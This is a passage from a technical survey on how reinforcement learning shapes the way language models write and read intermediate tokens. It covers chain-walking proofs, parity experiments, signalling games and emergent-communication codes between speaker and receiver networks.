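Yet reinforcement learning often improves a model quickly. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because the reward separates useful features from irrelevant ones. Across samples, features that affect success correlate with reward, while the rest cancel out. A model that imitates a worked solution has no reward to separate them, so it has to learn the author's incidental habits along with the method.

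GRPO can improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics by training only 13 numbers, with nearly all of the model frozen. These numbers take up 26 bytes and adjust the model along directions already prominent in its weights. Training them with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same numbers reached only 83%. On six harder mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers retained 87% of the improvement from full training.

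Thirteen numbers seem too few to build both a new circuit that writes a token and a new circuit that reads it, so most of this gain must come from abilities the model already had. However, Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make a small adjustment unusually effective. Reinforcement learning may also make larger changes when it can adjust every weight, even though a tiny change is enough.

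*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar distinction, arguing that a few well-aimed bits can move a model to behaviour close to what it already does but could not teach it a language from scratch. A shortage of bits is therefore a strong reason to doubt that reward alone can build complex circuits, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can establish a convention. Choosing between the two codes in the bit example takes one bit if the model can already copy and reverse a token.

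### The pull of the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting version. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. Suppose the pair in the bit example starts at p = q = 0.5, and the penalty is β times its total divergence from that start. Close to 0.5, moving both probabilities by u raises the reward by 2u² and the penalty by about 4βu². A β above 0.5 would therefore keep any code from forming. The penalties in use can be far weaker. Morris and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their harder mathematics problems and used no penalty on GSM8K.

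Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, even without a KL penalty for moving away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, it stayed closer to the original than a model given supervised training, and it forgot less. They attribute this to sampling, since training can reinforce only outputs the model already produces with some probability and so tends to find the successful behaviour closest to what the model already does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the effect to training on the model's own fresh samples rather than to the KL penalty.

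This favours reusing existing circuits wherever a good solution lies close to the starting model. If no existing pair of circuits solves the task, the nearest solution might require a new pair. We can learn little about that case from the language-model tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues chose, since a pretrained model already had some success on them.

### Starting from a shared language

The strongest reason to expect reuse is that a pretrained writer and reader usually share a code already, as with the written carry. In the bit example, this corresponds to starting at p = q = 0.95 instead of 0.5. The model already succeeds about 90% of the time, and both gradients are +0.9, so training strengthens the code it has. The reversed code would work equally well, but if the writer alone switched to it, success would fall below 10%.

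The writer and the reader still affect each other, but the effect is small when the reader starts near 1. Freezing the reader at 0.95 would hold the writer's gradient at 0.9, and a reader that kept improving could raise it only to 1. If the pair starts at 0.6, freezing the reader would hold the writer's gradient at 0.2, while a reader that kept improving could raise it fivefold. Co-evolution can therefore matter most where pretraining left the use of a token nearly undecided.

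Evidence from trained models suggests that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens the model already ranked highly. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, the two versions of a model preferred different tokens at only about 1% to 4% of positions. The original model was uncertain at most of these positions, and the trained model's choice was nearly always among the original's top five.

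They also let the original model write and replaced its token wherever the trained model would have chosen another. Its accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly. This match was guaranteed by the design. Both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text, including any tokens that depend on its reading circuit. The result therefore doesn't show that the original model's reading circuit could use the new tokens.

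In a second, more informative experiment, Akgül and colleagues generated a few hundred rollouts from the original model, marked which were correct, and trained only on the tokens at uncertain positions. They generated no new rollouts as the model changed. Across three model families, this matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. The rewards reflected how well the original reader used each token, so later improvements in the reader could not change what the writer was rewarded for. For these models and tasks, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning does not seem to require the writer and reader to keep adapting to each other.

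## Can reward for the final answer alone build a procedure that runs through tokens?

Reward for the final answer alone can teach a small transformer to write a token, read it back and use it to write the next one. In the clearest proof, training succeeds only if some examples need few steps, and a single mechanism does both the writing and the reading. In a second well-studied case, reward makes a model use a written procedure it had already learned from its training text. Neither result requires separate writing and reading mechanisms that adapt to each other.

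### Two chains and a starting point

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find the end of a chain. Each prompt lists the arrows of two separate chains of n vertices, in any order, followed by a starting vertex. With n = 3, the arrows might be 1→2, 2→3, 4→5 and 5→6. If the starting vertex is 1, the correct answer is 3. The model writes vertices until it produces the last vertex of either chain. Its reward is 1 if that vertex ends the chain containing the starting vertex and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote before, so guessing between the two ends succeeds half the time.

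The transformer has one attention layer, no neurons and no information about the order of tokens. Each arrow is a single token. The attention matrix A sets how much weight the latest token gives to each token in the text, and the value matrix V sets which vertices each of those tokens makes more likely. The attention is linear, meaning the model uses its attention scores directly as weights instead of first making them add up to 1.

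Suppose A gives a weight of 5 to the arrow that leaves the latest vertex and 0 to everything else. V adds each arrow's weight to the scores of both its endpoints, and a rule stops the model from writing the same vertex twice in a row. The walk from vertex 1 then goes as follows:

1. The latest token is 1, so the arrow 1→2 gets a weight of 5. Vertices 1 and 2 each score 5 and the other four score 0. The rule excludes vertex 1, so the model writes 2 with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%.
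2. The latest token is now 2, so the arrow 2→3 gets the weight of 5. Vertices 2 and 3 score 5, the rule excludes 2, and the model writes 3 with the same probability. Vertex 3 ends the chain, so the model stops with the correct answer.

The second step depends on the first only through the identity of the token "2". Vertex tokens have zero values in V, so the vertices written earlier contribute nothing, and the only useful information in the cached activations is the arrows from the prompt. If a researcher replaced the 2 with a 5, the model would most likely continue to 6 and get the answer wrong. So the weakest of the four claims, that a writer and a reader interact through tokens, is true of this model by construction.

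### Why the model has to write intermediate vertices

Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth transformer can solve every version of this task in one step. A fixed-depth transformer with limited-precision weights can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can take majority votes. Another class, NC¹, allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs.

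One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is deciding whether a long list of reshufflings of five objects puts them all back where they started. The proof converts this problem into one about following a path, and then into the two-chain task. A one-step solution to the two-chain task would therefore put the reshuffling problem in TC⁰, which would make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

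The theorem guarantees only that a one-step model will fail on at least one input at some chain length, so a deep model could still answer correctly on short chains without writing any intermediate steps. But the result also holds for any fixed number of written steps, so a model that solves the task at every length has to write more as the chains get longer.

The need to write intermediate tokens does not determine which ones the model writes. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a second solution that mostly walks backwards, occasionally steps forwards, and almost never leaves its chain. Its walk can be made arbitrarily long before it reaches the correct end, and it still earns nearly the full reward because the reward doesn't depend on length.

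Even so, training leads to the direct walk. The proof assumes that the model starts out slightly more likely to step forward than backward and has a real chance of switching chains. Under those conditions, training makes forward steps more likely and backward steps and switches less likely. A backward step indirectly lowers the expected reward because it lengthens the walk and gives the model more opportunities to jump to the wrong chain.

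### Why easy examples matter

After a jump of two or more places, the model has effectively lost track of where it started, because its next step depends only on the latest vertex. By symmetry, it is then equally likely to reach either end. A simplified version shows what this does to the training signal. Suppose each step goes forward with probability f and otherwise makes such a jump. From a start k steps from the end, the chance of success is

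S = ½ + ½fᵏ,

and its gradient with respect to f is ½k·fᵏ⁻¹. With f = 0.8, the gradient is 0.8 for a start two steps from the end and about 0.0004 for a start 50 steps away. Nearly every long walk contains a jump, so the model succeeds about half the time however its weights change slightly.

If training on the two-step examples raises f to 0.98, the gradient for the 50-step examples grows to about 9. The model can then learn from the 50-step examples, which provide most of the training signal from that point on.

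The two main theorems of Ran-Milo and colleagues make this precise. Let c be the share of training examples that are easy, meaning that they start within some fixed number of steps of the end. If c is above zero, the model learns to make each step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, in time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²). This holds for every starting point, including ones further from the end than any easy example. (The theorem also requires the remaining examples to be hard, with none of medium difficulty, but this is probably a limitation of the proof, since training works with medium examples too.) If every training example instead needs at least some fixed fraction of the full chain, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

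Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse the role of examples of intermediate difficulty. Their model has to apply a list of operations in order. They freeze the part that carries out each operation, so training only has to teach attention to find the next one. Beyond a critical list length, the initial gradient is exponentially small. With a mixture of lengths, the model learns the shorter problems first, and these make slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if the lengths increase in modest steps, but large gaps produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths.

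### Learning the walk from random weights

The theorems assume that only A is trained and that the model already favours forward steps at the start. Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran experiments without these simplifications, setting both matrices to random numbers close to zero and training them together on sampled rollouts. The resulting models answered 100% of test examples correctly for chains of 4 and 8 vertices and 99.3% for chains of 12. For chains of 12, 94.2% of all answers came from a direct walk along the chain.

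In another run, they trained a model on chains of 12 vertices with starting points at most four steps from the end. It solved every test example, including those that needed 11 steps. The architecture makes this generalisation easier than it would be for a language model, because the model has no information about how many steps it has taken and so must process the eleventh step the same way as the first.

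These experiments support the second of the four claims, that some pairs first appear in reinforcement learning. The models had no pretraining or worked examples and initially behaved almost at random, so their ability to write a vertex and then use it came from reward for the last token.

### One mechanism in both roles

The walk still isn't an example of a writer and a reader that adapt to each other. At each step, the same two matrices read the latest vertex and write the next one. The writer and the reader therefore change together, as the third claim requires, but only because they are the same circuit.

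One part of the co-evolution account does apply, because the credit for a step depends on how well the model handles the next one. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) measure this credit with a "task-advantage ratio", which is the chance of success if the model makes a certain choice at a certain step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. Training reinforces the choice if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if below 1.

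Suppose the model in the three-vertex example is at an early stage, with a weight of 1 on the outgoing arrow instead of 5, so it takes the correct step about 40% of the time. From vertex 2, the ratio for stepping to 3 is about 2.9, because that step ends the walk correctly. From vertex 1, the ratio for stepping to 2 is only about 1.3, because the model may still go wrong afterwards. If the step from vertex 2 went to a random vertex, reaching 2 would not raise the chance of ending correctly, and the ratio for the first step would be exactly 1.

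However, the fourth claim, that each side's change depended on the other's, does not clearly apply to the walk, because the walk has no separate reader that a researcher could freeze while the writer continued to learn.

In the runs from random weights, A and V did depend on each other. The model's scores come from the product of the two matrices, so the gradient for each contains the other. But the matrices combine within a single forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation connects them, as it would in next-token pretraining, and no sampled token has to carry information between them.

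### The same effect in pretrained language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the role of easy examples in two pretrained models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations for 15 variables. A variable depended on up to two others, and every value was 0 or 1. The hardest problems had a chain of 14 dependencies between a known value and the target. The researchers trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for the correct final answer and for using the requested format. The scores below are for the hardest problems, where a guess is right about half the time.

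| Dependencies in the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training only on the target problems left both models at about chance, while training only on easier problems worked well. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because with three difficulty levels in each mixture, Qwen reached 96.8% when the levels were spread out and 52.9% when all three were hard.

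The same pattern appeared, less sharply, in a 100-million-parameter model that had learned from worked solutions with up to 10 operations. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested it on problems with 20 operations and counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. It solved 43% after training on 20-operation problems alone and 85% after training on problems with 10 to 20 operations.

Another language model classified 100 of the trained Qwen model's correct solutions to a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies. It classified 98 as following the efficient method, which is to trace the dependencies back from the target to a known value and then compute forwards.

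These results fit the theory but are weak evidence that reward built a new writer and reader. Both models had surely seen plenty of worked algebra in pretraining, and the prompt asked them to show their reasoning. Small improvements in steps a model could already perform can also produce a large rise in accuracy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that if the steps succeed independently, the chance of completing a chain is the product of their success rates. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 14 steps correctly about 4% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 87% of the time. The jump from chance to 96% is therefore compatible with reuse of existing abilities.

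### Parity with rare worked examples

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the training text already contains the procedure. The model receives 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. This is the parity problem, because the answer depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Most training sequences give the answer immediately. The rest first list the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so each new term needs only the previous one and one more input.

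A small transformer can represent the direct answer because parity doesn't need many dependent steps, so unlike in the chain task, the written tokens aren't needed to make up for a lack of depth. But the direct answer is hard to learn. Changing any one of the 50 inputs reverses it, so a rule that leaves out even one input is right only half the time, and learning part of the rule doesn't improve accuracy. The running products avoid this by breaking the problem into easy steps.

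When a quarter of the sequences included the running products, next-token pretraining taught the model to write them about 25% of the time. It answered correctly when it wrote them and guessed when it didn't, which gives an overall accuracy of 62.5%. But when the model always chose its most likely token, its accuracy stayed at about 50% even after more than 10 million sequences.

The first two tokens explain why. A long answer always starts with x₁, and a short answer equals x₁ half the time. If a quarter of the sequences are long, the first token is x₁ with probability 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Given that token, the sequence is long with probability 0.25/0.625 = 40%, so the most likely next token ends the answer, and the model writes x₁ and stops. If a share p of the sequences are long, the chance of continuing after x₁ is 2p/(1+p), which exceeds one half only when p is above a third. Tsilivis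 and colleagues found the same threshold in their trained transformers.

They then switched to GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. After training on a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used in pretraining, the model's accuracy rose to 100% and its typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

Training only on the model's correct answers is a simpler method that shows why this happens so quickly. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so discarding the wrong answers doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 5%, it takes four rounds to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, but in their proof the reward checks every written step. For reward based on the final answer alone, the evidence is experimental.

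### Reward could not replace the missing demonstrations

The parity model could write and use running products before it received any reward. Reinforcement learning reused this ability and made the model do so more often. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that paired circuits for writing and using tokens first appear during reinforcement learning, and explaining it doesn't require either circuit to have adapted to the other.

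The timing of the switch to reinforcement learning supports this reading. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched too early, the answers could become longer without becoming accurate. When only 5% of the sequences were long, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining steps and succeeded more often after 50,000. Reward could make the model use the long form more often, but it couldn't reliably compensate if the model had not yet learned that form well.

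Barzilai and colleagues help explain why. They assume that a model already has the individual skills and needs to learn which to use at each step. If partly correct chains succeed more often than wrong ones, training finds the full chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Otherwise, the number of updates can grow exponentially. Parity over a fixed set of 50 inputs is a natural example of the slower case, since a chain that omits one input does no better than a guess. The chain task avoids this problem because some examples start near the end, where a single correct step earns the reward. In the parity experiments, the worked examples serve the same purpose as these easy examples.

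Multiplication gave similar results. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on five-digit problems, a quarter of which showed the full working. Before GRPO, the models could already produce correct answers with full working when sampled, so reward did not create the ability. Their accuracy was close to zero when they chose their most likely tokens, but it rose rapidly under GRPO. In the hardest setting, with seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of the examples, the models never learned to write out the working during pretraining, and reinforcement learning did not succeed.

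New circuits are harder to rule out in the results for a pretrained language model. Tsilivis and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on school-level word problems, keeping the worked solution in 5% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained with worked solutions in every example. Accuracy then kept rising, and the model's text began to differ from the solutions it had been shown. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the model was drawing on material from pretraining. That would also be reuse, but accuracy and response length can't rule out that some of the later gain came from new circuits.

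## Do a sender and a receiver trained by reward settle on a shared code?

Two networks that share a reward can settle on a code that nobody gave them, but the code may be poor, or the sender may emit the same message whatever it sees. In the chain-walking model, one circuit was both sender and receiver. Researchers who study emergent communication usually train a separate sender and receiver, so they can change one and see how the other responds.

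### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard set-up in 1969. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) describe it in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players receive a payoff if the receiver chooses it. The signals have no meaning at the start.

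In a perfect code, which Lewis called a signalling system, the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act. With N states and N signals there are N! such codes, all equally good. That makes 6 codes for three states and 40,320 for eight. The bit example, with its copying and reversed codes, is the case N = 2.

The players can also get stuck in a pooling equilibrium, where the sender uses one signal for every state and the receiver ignores it. Neither player can do better by changing alone, as in the bit example when both probabilities were 0.5.

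With three or more states, the players can use one signal for several states and separate signals for others. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example with three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 for states 1 and 2, and either signal 2 or signal 3 for state 3. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 or act 2 at random, and answers the other signals with act 3. The act matches the state two thirds of the time. If the sender alone switched to a separate signal for each state, using signal 2 for state 2, the receiver would still answer signal 2 with act 3, and success would fall to one half.

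### When simple learners find a good code

Much of the theory concerns a very simple form of reinforcement learning. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls labelled with signals, and draws one to choose what to send. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls labelled with acts. Each player adds another ball of the kind it drew after a success and changes nothing after a failure.

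Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that this rule leads to a perfect code when there are two equally likely states and two signals. The rule is less reliable in larger games. Barrett and Zollman report 1,000 simulated runs of each game, with a million plays per run, and count a run as a failure if its success rate stays below 80%. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The failed runs still did better than chance.

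A rising reward doesn't guarantee a good code. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected payoff increases on average throughout learning, but with positive probability the players still end up using one signal for several states, or several signals for one state.

A shared code is less likely to emerge when some states are more common than others. Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that complete pooling is then possible even with two states, and becomes more likely as the difference in their probabilities grows. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that always guesses that state is right 90% of the time without any signal.

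Whether players reach a shared code also depends on the learning rule. In the eight-state game, Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, which raised the share of runs that ended at or near a perfect code from 41% to 89%. They also prove that players who keep a choice after success and pick at random after failure always reach a perfect code, although occasional errors can make them lose it. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer proves the same convergence for a rule in which a signal that comes to stand for one state becomes less available for others.

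GRPO lowers the probability of below-average rollouts, so it is closer to the urn rule with penalties than to the basic urn rule. That might make pooling less likely, but pooling has still occurred in neural networks trained with a similar method.

### A code for rules

The most relevant experiment is in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026). A speaker network receives two to four worked examples of a rule that transforms a small coloured grid. The rule applies one to three operations in order, such as rotating the grid, recolouring some cells or letting the coloured cells fall to one side. The speaker emits eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. An executor network receives only those symbols and a new grid, and has to produce the transformed grid. The networks share no weights, and the symbols have no meaning in advance.

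The speaker learns from reward by a method much like GRPO, with four sampled messages for each problem. The executor learns by supervised training on the correct grid, which gives it much more detailed feedback than a reward would.

Capone tested the pair on 100 three-step rules whose transformations did not appear in training, even in rotated, reflected or recoloured form. An answer counted as correct only if the whole grid was right.

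| How the speaker learned | Order of training problems | New three-step rules solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | one-step rules first, then two, then three | 15.8% |
| Reward | two-step rules first | 3.2% |
| Reward | all lengths from the start | 2.3% |
| Reward plus an information term | all lengths from the start | 15.0% |
| Gradients through the symbols | one-step rules first | 19.1% |
| Gradients, with real-valued vectors as messages | one-step rules first | 19.2% |

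In the fifth row, training passes the executor's error back to the speaker through an approximation that treats the choice of symbol as if it were smooth. Comparing the last two rows suggests that using discrete symbols has almost no effect on performance by itself. Learning from reward lowers performance by about three more percentage points, if training starts with the short rules.

These results depended on a speaker that could already tell the rules apart. Capone trained the speaker's visual front end separately, without rewards or rule labels, and then froze it. It could identify the rule behind an unseen set of examples 93% of the time. When the front end also had to learn through the channel, accuracy on new rules fell to 1.7% with reward and 7.7% with gradients. Reward was much better at attaching symbols to distinctions the network already made than at teaching it those distinctions.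 A pretrained language model already makes many such distinctions before reinforcement learning begins.

To check that the executor used the symbols, Capone gave it the message from a different problem. On unfamiliar two-step rules, the share of cells it got right fell from 81% to 36% for the reward-trained pair and from 87% to 35% for the gradient-trained pair. Almost no complete grids were correct. This test establishes the weakest of the four claims, that a writer and a reader interact through tokens.

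In a second test, Capone replaced the executor with a fresh one and trained it on the frozen speaker's messages. After 8,000 steps, the fresh executor solved 11% to 12% of the new rules from the reward-trained code and 15% from the gradient-trained code. It solved only 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages between problems. Since another network could learn the code, it was not specific to the original pair.

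### How the code collapses

When reward training included rules of all lengths from the start, the speaker sent nearly the same message for every rule. This is called pooling, and it persists because the executor learns to ignore uninformative messages, after which the speaker cannot earn more reward by changing them.

Starting with one-step rules avoids the trap because a constant message does measurably worse on them than an informative one. A useful message is then established before the executor has learned to ignore it. The chain-walking model also needed easy examples, but in its case because a long walk gave almost no signal about any single step. Gradient training reached 18.4% to 19.3% in every order, without needing to start with short rules, because its error signal carries information about how to make the speaker's message more useful to the executor.

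The information term prevents collapse more directly. It rewards the speaker for producing different symbol probabilities on different problems, and is zero when the probabilities are the same for every problem. Although the term doesn't involve the executor, it raised accuracy under mixed training from 2.3% to 15.0%. Neither assigning separate credit to each symbol nor sampling more messages helped.

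More varied messages alone don't ensure that the pair can solve new rules. A reward based only on the cells that a rule changes roughly doubled the number of different messages for the 30 basic operations, but half of the operations still shared a single message, and the pair solved only 1.9% of the new rules. Across 50 reward-trained runs, those whose messages better identified the rule tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

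A code that avoids collapse can still be coarse. On 239 families of more varied grid puzzles, the reward-trained speaker used about 50 distinct messages. A decoder identified the puzzle family from these messages 9% of the time, compared with 42% for the gradient-trained speaker's messages. The number of possible messages wasn't the limit, since eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 allow about a trillion, and doubling the message length or quadrupling the alphabet didn't help.

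It is unclear how often collapse will occur elsewhere. It never occurred with another set of 17 operations, and Capone tried four explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

A small pilot found the same failure in language models. Capone used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, one as speaker and one as executor, and trained adapters that made up less than 2% of the weights. The speaker wrote eight symbols from a set of 32 tokens with no English meaning. The code collapsed in all four runs that mixed the rule lengths and in all four that started with short rules. With the information term, seven of the eight saved models that Capone evaluated had an informative code, and these solved 6% to 8% of the new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control. The reward also differed from the main experiments, so the pilot is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that pretraining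 alone protects an invented code from collapse.

### Does the message inform, and does the receiver use it?

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a sender's messages depend on what it saw or what it is about to do, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour. Signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even a very informative message, as the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes.

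Lowe and colleagues trained two agents on games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed every round, and the agents could exchange messages before acting. The agents' messages came to predict their own actions, but this didn't show that the communication was useful, because the relationship was about as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. In games with two actions, the information that messages carried about the sender's action was 0.202 with the real channel and 0.198 with the scrambled one.

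The cause was that each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers sorted situations by the action to take, so even an untrained message output varied with the action (0.171). With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues tested whether the receiver used the messages by changing the message, holding everything else fixed, and measuring the change in the receiver's action probabilities. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. It was at or very near its minimum in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. Both agents could already see all the payoffs, so the messages gave them little new information.

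Lowe and colleagues also advise against testing for communication by removing the channel from a trained agent, because the network may fail on the unfamiliar blank input even if it never used the messages. Capone's swap avoids much of this problem by replacing one real message with another.

### Information and co-adaptation

Poor performance can mean that the messages are ambiguous or that the listener misreads them. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show how to separate the two in a game where a listener must reconstruct an object X from a message M. The listener assigns probabilities ρ(x|m) to the possible objects, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Let ρ* be the best possible listener for the speaker's current code. Then

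L = H(X|M) + E_m[ D_KL( ρ*(·|m) ‖ ρ(·|m) ) ].

The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. The second, the co-adaptation loss, is the gap between the actual listener and the best one.

Suppose there are two equally likely objects. If the speaker always gives them different signals but the listener assigns only 80% probability to the right object, the loss is 0.22, all of it from co-adaptation. If the speaker uses the wrong signal 20% of the time and the listener correctly allows for this, the loss is 0.50, all of it from missing information. If the speaker uses the same signal for both objects (complete pooling), the information loss is 0.69.

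The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation term of the loss, while the speaker is trained on both terms. Training therefore pushes the speaker both to make its code clearer in general and to fit it to its current listener. The pressure to fit the listener disappears as the listener approaches its optimum.

Computing the best listener exactly is impractical for a large set of objects, so Rita and colleagues estimate it. They freeze the speaker, train a fresh listener on its messages until it stops improving, and treat that listener's loss as the information loss. The original listener's extra loss is the co-adaptation loss. Capone ran a similar test and found that fresh executors solved at most 3% of the new rules from collapsed codes, so the main problem was missing information in the messages rather than the original executor.

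Rita and colleagues also tested how the listener's training affects the speaker's code. Their objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, and training used 4,000 of the million combinations. One speaker trained in the usual way, alongside a listener that learned continuously. For the other, the researchers restarted the listener after every speaker update and trained it only until it began to overfit. They then tested both speakers' codes with new listeners. On unseen objects, average accuracy per attribute was 58% for the code developed with the continuously trained listener and 95% for the code developed with the restarted one.

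This is direct evidence that the way a listener learns can change how the speaker develops, which is half of the strictest claim about co-evolution. The other half, that the speaker shapes the listener, is easier to accept because the listener learns from whatever messages the speaker sends. The result also shows that close mutual adaptation isn't always good, since the continuously trained listener overfitted to its training objects and the speaker adapted to that overfitting.

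### When the receiver also learns from reward

Capone's executor and Rita's listener were both shown the correct answers during training. When a language model is trained with reward for its final answer, the circuit that reads the generated tokens usually gets only the reward, so its task is harder.

Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, show that a speaker and a listener can still settle on a shared code when both are trained by reward. The speaker describes a photograph in ten symbols, and the listener has to pick it out from many others. Both learn by policy gradient, and they did better than a pair in which the listener was supervised. When the researchers randomly masked some symbols, the speaker learned to send redundant messages that the listener could use even with symbols missing, although the speaker never found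 out which ones had been lost.

*Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) reports more mixed results with two small transformers that shared no weights. They learned to name four observations reliably and nine out of ten in a larger game, but only a small portion of a much larger set. Bhardwaj describes the same feedback as in the bit example, in which a message that succeeds by chance grows into a convention. Chance successes are rarer when there are many states and messages.

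### One language model in both roles

Unlike these sender-receiver pairs, a language model writes and reads with the same weights, which should make agreement easier. *Learning Translations* (2024) notes that sending a message can't earn a reward until a listener knows how to use it. With shared weights, what the model learns in one role can at least affect the other.

Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a shared code, though. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) calls a code asymmetric if an agent uses words differently when sending and receiving. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), agents trained in pairs, with each agent taking both roles, but each developed its own way of speaking and couldn't fully understand its own messages. The agents in *NeLLCom-X* (2024) used the same representations of words and meanings for speaking and listening, but still had to practice talking to themselves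 to keep their speaking and listening aligned. A language model gets this practice in every rollout, because it reads what it has just written.

Pretraining also links the sender and receiver roles. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), an extra objective makes listeners more likely to use the speaker's word when they speak. Next-token prediction has a similar effect, since a model that learns from a text also learns to write it.

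But shared weights make the evidence harder to interpret. The agents that Lowe and colleagues studied sent messages that were informative even though no agent used them, because each agent's messages and actions came from the same layers. A language model's tokens could likewise reveal its intermediate results even if no later circuit uses those tokens.

Starting with a common language protects against collapse, because a writer that always produced the same carry digit would lose reward at once. As in the bit example, it also reduces the need for co-adaptation. Capone's pilot removed this advantage by using meaningless tokens, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a model can use English.

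Reward may still pull a model away from the language it started with. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards and proves that, in its setting, preventing this drift lowers the expected reward. It attributes the drift in current reasoning models to training on novel tasks. If so, co-adaptation would have the most opportunity to develop on problems for which ordinary language works badly, and strange words in reasoning traces might be a sign of it.

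A new code is less likely to form when the reader can see the prompt, because it may get the information there instead of from the token. Capone's executor did not have that option. Lowe and colleagues found that agents ignored messages when they could observe the same information directly. In signalling games where some states are more likely than others, a receiver that is usually right without a signal can lead the players to pool, meaning that the sender uses the same signal for different states.

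Agents can learn to communicate even when they have other sources of information. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, two agents had to choose a tool for a piece of fruit, and they communicated even though the objects offered reliable clues and the agents remembered the conversation. A language model is most like Capone's executor when a result takes more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, because the prompt is then a poor substitute for the generated token.

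## What does reinforcement learning change inside a language model?

Researchers have compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In most of these comparisons, training mainly changed when and how strongly the model used abilities it already had. Some studies also report new parts, such as attention heads that appear to matter only after training, but the evidence that they are new is fairly weak. None of the comparisons tests whether a circuit that writes a token and a circuit that reads it changed together.

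### Comparing a model before and after training

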